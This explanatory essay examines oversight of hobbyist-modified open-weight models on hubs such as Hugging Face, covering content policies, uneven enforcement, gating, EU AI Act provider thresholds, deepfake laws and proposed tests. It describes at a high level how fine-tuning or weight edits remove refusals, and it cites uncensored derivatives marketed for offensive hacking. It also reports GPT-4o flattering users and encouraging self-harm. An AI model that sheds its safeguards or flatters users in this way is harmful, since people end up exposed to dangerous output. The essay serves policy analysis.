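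The shape of the trees also makes the problem easier to manage. If most derivatives are one step from a few hundred popular parents, a hub could send useful warnings without a perfect family tree of three million models. A reliable record of each model's immediate parents, including every parent of a merge, would cover most cases in which a fault spreads widely. For the many fine-tunes that nobody builds on, users would learn more from a test of the model itself than from its ancestry.

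## Who checks these models: hub rules, law and proposals

Neither Hugging Face's rules nor the law in the EU, the UK or the US requires anyone to run a general safety test on a typical hobbyist model before it goes online. Six parties could run one, and each has some duties and some freedom to do more.

| Party | Must do | May do | Usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory | In the EU, publish some information about the model, and test for serious risks if it is very large | Set licence terms, test how the model behaves after changes | Tests the official release only |
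| Modifier | Follow the parent's licence and the hub's rules | Test, document or restrict the model | Uploads it without a safety test |
| Redistributor | Follow the same licence and rules | Compare each copy with the original | Compresses and uploads |
| Hub | Act on illegal content it knows about | Scan, restrict or remove models | Scans files for harmful code, removes some reported models |
| Application builder | Follow the rules for its kind of application | Test the model in use, add filters | Seldom checks the output, at least in public demos |
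| State | Enforce its laws | Test models itself | Tests a few prominent official releases |

The laboratory has the most staff and the best tests, but it loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over three million downloads a month, in the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses this contrast to explain why open models need different safeguards. For example, a laboratory could alter its own model before release, as an attacker would, and measure how much of the safety training survives.

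An application builder sees how people use the model and can filter their requests and its answers. But these filters don't cover copies that people run at home.

### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy, dated 10 April 2025, covers models as well as text and pictures. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to a copy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code and, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, sexual content that involves minors or people who haven't consented.

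The company can remove a model, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. It also reserves the right to moderate other content as machine learning develops. A maker who disagrees with a decision can complain by email or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

One clause requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to minimise the risk of people using it to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty of Australian users. The clause probably exists because Australia has binding rules for websites that distribute AI models. It is the closest the policy comes to requiring uploaders to check their models first, but it doesn't specify a test.

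None of the quoted rules bans uncensored models as such. An altered model breaks the rule on hacking only if its maker designed it for hacking, and the best evidence of that is usually the maker's own description. GitHub takes a similar approach to tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, looking at each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it.

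Hugging Face has preferred to negotiate with makers. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment on the model's page but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo. Hugging Face later disabled downloads too. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent a core value and promised to seek collaborative solutions to disputes between users and makers, "intervening only when necessary".

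### How it enforces the rules

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still offered another altered GLM-5.3, whose name didn't mention attacks. Nothing published shows whether the two had different weights. If the weights were the same, the removed model was still available under another name.

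Other makers hadn't changed their advertising. One described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. That seems to plainly violate the ban on generating malicious code. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

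It may have received a complaint about one and not the rest. When Transformer asked about pornographic deepfake models, a spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, including content people reported. The spokesperson didn't answer a follow-up question about whether the company looked for such models itself.

Enforcement has been uneven on political subjects too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. In one case a co-founder cited the company's rule against impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to the Biden models.

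These are journalists' examples, and models that Hugging Face removed quickly are much harder to find afterwards. A fair measure of enforcement would count reports, removals and the time between them. Even so, models that openly advertise a prohibited use are the easiest violations to find, so the fact that these stayed online suggests that the company doesn't search for them systematically.

### Reporting, gating and scanning

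Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face through a menu on its page by choosing a reason and adding a description. According to the company's *Moderation* help page, the report opens a public discussion. That suits a complaint about a broken file, but if a woman reports an adapter made to produce sexual images of her, the discussion would draw attention to it. She can write privately to the company's safety address instead, if she knows the address exists.

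A maker can gate a model, which requires users to log in, accept the maker's conditions and share their contact details before they can download the files. The maker can approve each request by hand or let the hub approve them automatically. The altered GLM-5.3 that stayed online is gated in this way. With automatic approval, the hub checks almost nothing about the applicant, and anyone who gets access can upload an ungated copy. Ines, the horror writer, could use gating to keep children away from her narrator, but a determined teenager would accept the conditions and get access anyway.

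Hugging Face also has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which warns people about violent or sexual content. As with gating, the maker normally decides whether to apply it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* presents the tag as a way to keep people from seeing such content unexpectedly, so it doesn't indicate whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

The scan for harmful code is the only routine check on uploads. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, notes that users can see the results before they download a model. A user could easily mistake a clean scan for a safety test of the model.

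### Civitai and the payment companies

Payment processors pushed Civitai to ban models of real people in 2025. A payment company can threaten a hub's income without proving that any model is illegal, and it can act much faster than a legislature. It is also not accountable to the hub's users, and could apply the same pressure to legal erotic fiction.

According to 404 Media, users began organising an archive on Discord as soon as Civitai indicated that its rules would change, before it announced the ban. Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed their models.

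The number of models they moved to Hugging Face is about one-seventh of the number *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted, mostly on Civitai. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and other copies may have gone elsewhere. But it suggests that a ban can make many models harder to find even when users organise against it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, announced on 3 September 2026, hadn't closed by 4 December. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December, but Delangue said this hadn't stopped the plan.

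Huang made fairly specific promises about openness. He wrote that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that developers could choose their own cloud and chips, without needing Nvidia hardware. On safety, he wrote only that Nvidia's resources "can help improve" the platform's reliability, safety and model evaluation, among other things. He gave no budget or timetable and promised no new checks on uploads.

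Critics have mostly worried about competition. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) expects owning Hugging Face to give Nvidia an incentive to favour its own products over its competitors'. Nvidia has more than 500 of its own models on the hub. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

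The purchase's effect on hobbyist models is hard to predict. Nvidia could easily pay for testing on a scale that Hugging Face hasn't attempted, and it would have more to lose from a scandal. But it sells the chips people use to train and run models, so it has little commercial reason to make uploading harder.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines who counts as a provider. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

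Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious risks and reduce the risks they find.

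Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a change is that significant when it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

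The 6 is the sum of about two operations per weight per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change.

Suppose Ines fully fine-tunes an 8B model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels. Her training takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

If the laboratory trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, it used

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

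She used less than a millionth of the computation that went into training the original model. To reach one third, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, she would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many as she used.

If she can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use 10²³ instead for an ordinary general-purpose model. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²², which she would reach after training on roughly 700 billion tokens. That is still far more than a hobbyist can do at home. Merging involves no training, and quantizing usually involves little or none.

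The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that not every modification should count as a new model and that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares students and small companies from paperwork designed for AI labs.

But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Training on a few harmful examples can break a model's safeguards, and someone who removes refusals by editing the weights may do no training. The makers of nearly all uncensored models therefore fall far below the threshold. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion", so the Commission might have room to act on a small but dangerous change, although the Commission's FAQ gives no sign that it plans to.

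The laboratory may not have to run safety tests on the 8B model either, because training it took about a fourteenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Most parent models that hobbyists can fine-tune at home are about this size or smaller, so the Act's testing duties mostly apply to models that few hobbyists can train.

A laboratory that gates a model could lose the open-source exemption if it uses the addresses it collects for marketing. PPC Land reports that collecting personal data in return for access counts as charging for the model, unless the data serve only security purposes. Ines wouldn't be affected, because she isn't a provider.

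### Duties of application builders

A company that builds a product on Ines's model has its own duties. According to PPC Land, the original provider normally stays responsible for the model, while the company that puts it into an application for the EU market must make the application comply. A chatbot, for example, must tell people they are talking to a machine. Stricter rules apply to applications used for purposes such as recruitment or deciding who gets a loan.

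The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software as well as physical goods. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist like Ines should not normally be liable under it. A company that sells a product containing her model can be liable if a defect injures someone, and it can't avoid that liability by showing that the fault was in her weights. The company therefore has a financial reason to test the model.

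### What changed in EU law in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk applications until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The law firm Cooley notes that the package didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, or the Commission's powers to enforce them, which began in August 2026. The one-third criterion comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation.

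The package also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers systems that remove clothes from existing photos, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The law firm Paul Weiss says the ban is not limited to purpose-built "nudifier" apps.

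It is less clear how far the ban reaches on a model hub. The Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A Hugging Face demo that undresses people in uploaded photos is a system, but an adapter file that has to be loaded into an image generator may not be. Michael McNamara, one of the members of parliament who led the negotiations, called the measure an "outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether it also covers the model files those apps use.

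### What the law requires of hubs

In the EU, the Digital Services Act of 2022 governs websites that store other people's content. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of it. It must let people report illegal content easily, decide on their reports and explain its reasons to users whose content it restricts. Larger platforms must also offer an internal complaints process and cooperate with certified dispute bodies.

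The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users upload, so a hub can wait for reports, as Hugging Face appears to do with most models. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks. Hugging Face has reported 18 million users worldwide, although the law also counts visitors without accounts.

These duties apply only to content that breaks some other law. An uncensored language model is generally legal, so the hub wouldn't have to remove one because of a report that it answers every harmful request. The hub's own policy goes further than the law here, so its enforcement matters more.

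### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

British and American laws on sexual deepfakes mostly cover the pictures and the people who make or share them. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create one without consent, or to ask someone else to create it.

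In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Under this rule, a hub might have to delete a sample picture from an adapter's page but be free to leave the adapter online. The victim would then have to make a new request for each picture made with it.

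Lawmakers have gone further on child abuse images, partly because hobbyist models are now so widely used to make them. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open image generators are now the most common tools for making this material. In response, the UK government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to produce child abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years.

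US federal law prohibits realistic computer-generated child abuse images and requires online services to report any they find, but doesn't require them to search. These provisions cover images rather than the models that generate them. Prosecutors might be able to bring an aiding charge against someone who knowingly supplied a model for making such images, but they would have to prove the supplier's intent.

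Testing whether a model will produce child abuse images is legally risky, because a researcher who prompts it to find out may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the UK government proposed to let authorised testers do this lawfully. Without such permission, neither hobbyists nor hubs can run the test without legal risk.

### Removing models or restricting access

Hubs could remove more models under their existing rules. The case for removal is strongest for adapters made to generate sexual depictions of a particular person and for models advertised for crime, since their purpose is clear and few legitimate users would lose anything. Acting against accounts that copy prohibited models in bulk would also help. A ban on all models with weakened refusals would be much harder to defend, because it would affect novelists, security workers and makers who weakened a model by accident.

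Removing a model from a popular hub will stop some users, because many only know how to install models from there. The usual objection is that determined users can still get the model, since people keep copies and other hubs will host them. A stronger objection is that makers can keep a prohibited model online by changing its description, so a rule based on advertised purpose mainly catches makers who are careless or honest. To catch the others, the hub would have to test what the models do.

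Gated access is a milder option. A hub could require users to verify their identity before getting models with dangerous abilities. This would discourage casual misuse and give investigators a record, while keeping the models available to security teams and researchers. Under today's gating, makers decide who gets access, but most have neither the time nor the means to check applicants, so the hub would have to decide instead.

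Gating stops working once one approved user leaks the file. Verification can also deter honest users. A therapist who runs a model at home for privacy, or a dissident who uses one to discuss censored subjects, may not want a company to keep their name. Gating therefore makes most sense in the first weeks after a release. Casper and colleagues recommend research on such staged releases, in which a laboratory watches how people use a model under partial access and can still change its plans before publishing the weights.

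### Required tests and labels

A hub could run a short standard test on new derivatives and publish each result next to the parent model's. Almost no model cards give users this comparison, and it wouldn't depend on the maker's skill or honesty. The test could include harmful requests, harmless requests that models often refuse, and a few general questions, so that users could see lost safeguards and needless refusals.

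The cost of testing new language models looks manageable. Hugging Face grew by about 2,200 models a day in 2026, and about 13.5% of its models are tagged for text generation, so perhaps 300 of each day's new models are language models. If each test took an hour on a graphics card rented at $3 an hour, testing them all would cost about $900 a day, or $330,000 a year. Actual uploads are higher than the growth figure because people also delete models, and large models cost more to run. The hub could cut the cost by testing only models that reach a certain number of downloads.

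Makers could still tune their models to the test, as some did for the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the hub would have to keep part of the test secret and replace it regularly. A small test would also measure small changes unreliably, so reporting a range would be better than ranking models by differences of a point or two. A label showing that a model refuses nothing would also attract people who want an uncensored model.

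Making uploaders responsible for the test would be worse. Thousands of uploads are student exercises that nobody else will run, and a hobbyist who fears a penalty might upload the model somewhere with no rules. A label with the parent model's name and the words "no safety test" would be a more reasonable minimum. The hub could add it automatically when the uploader leaves those fields blank.

### Safeguards that survive modification

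All these measures apply only on the hub. A safeguard built into the weights would also work in copies on home computers, other hubs and criminals' servers, without anyone having to monitor them. The most promising method is for the laboratory to remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon cannot explain how to make one, even after a hobbyist weakens its refusals.

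Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in several experiments. They also report that one filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, but that method removed many harmless documents too. Another team found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Laboratories often don't publish how much they filtered, which makes it hard to work out why the results differ.

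Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but much less well for general tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. It would therefore do little to preserve the refusals that ordinary fine-tuning weakens. Removing all knowledge of hacking would also make a model worse at finding and fixing security flaws, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

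Laboratories can also train a model to resist later changes, or try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so these methods can only make harmful changes more expensive. Raising the cost from a few dollars to many thousands may still be worthwhile, but only until one person pays it and uploads the result, because everyone else can then download the model for free.

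The survey lists 16 unsolved technical problems, and several concern monitoring models after release. Researchers still have no reliable way to track where open models spread, how people use them or how much harm they cause. Methods for recovering a model's ancestry could help track its spread. Without better information on use and harm, lawmakers can't easily tell which duties would prevent enough harm to justify the burden they impose.

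### Leaving the rules as they are

Some people oppose adding new duties. Fraud, hacking and child abuse images are already crimes whatever tool a person uses, and most fine-tunes have too few users to do much damage. New rules would fall mainly on volunteers and students who upload under their own names, while criminals could keep their models private. Open models also let researchers study and repair safety problems without asking a company's permission, and heavy duties could discourage that work.

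This argument is a good one against making every hobbyist file a safety report, but it is less convincing against duties for hubs and large repackagers, which have more money and reach far more people. Criminal law also does little about accidents. If Ines's horror narrator encourages a suicidal reader because her training weakened its refusals, she probably hasn't committed a crime, and the reader had no way of knowing that nobody had tested it.
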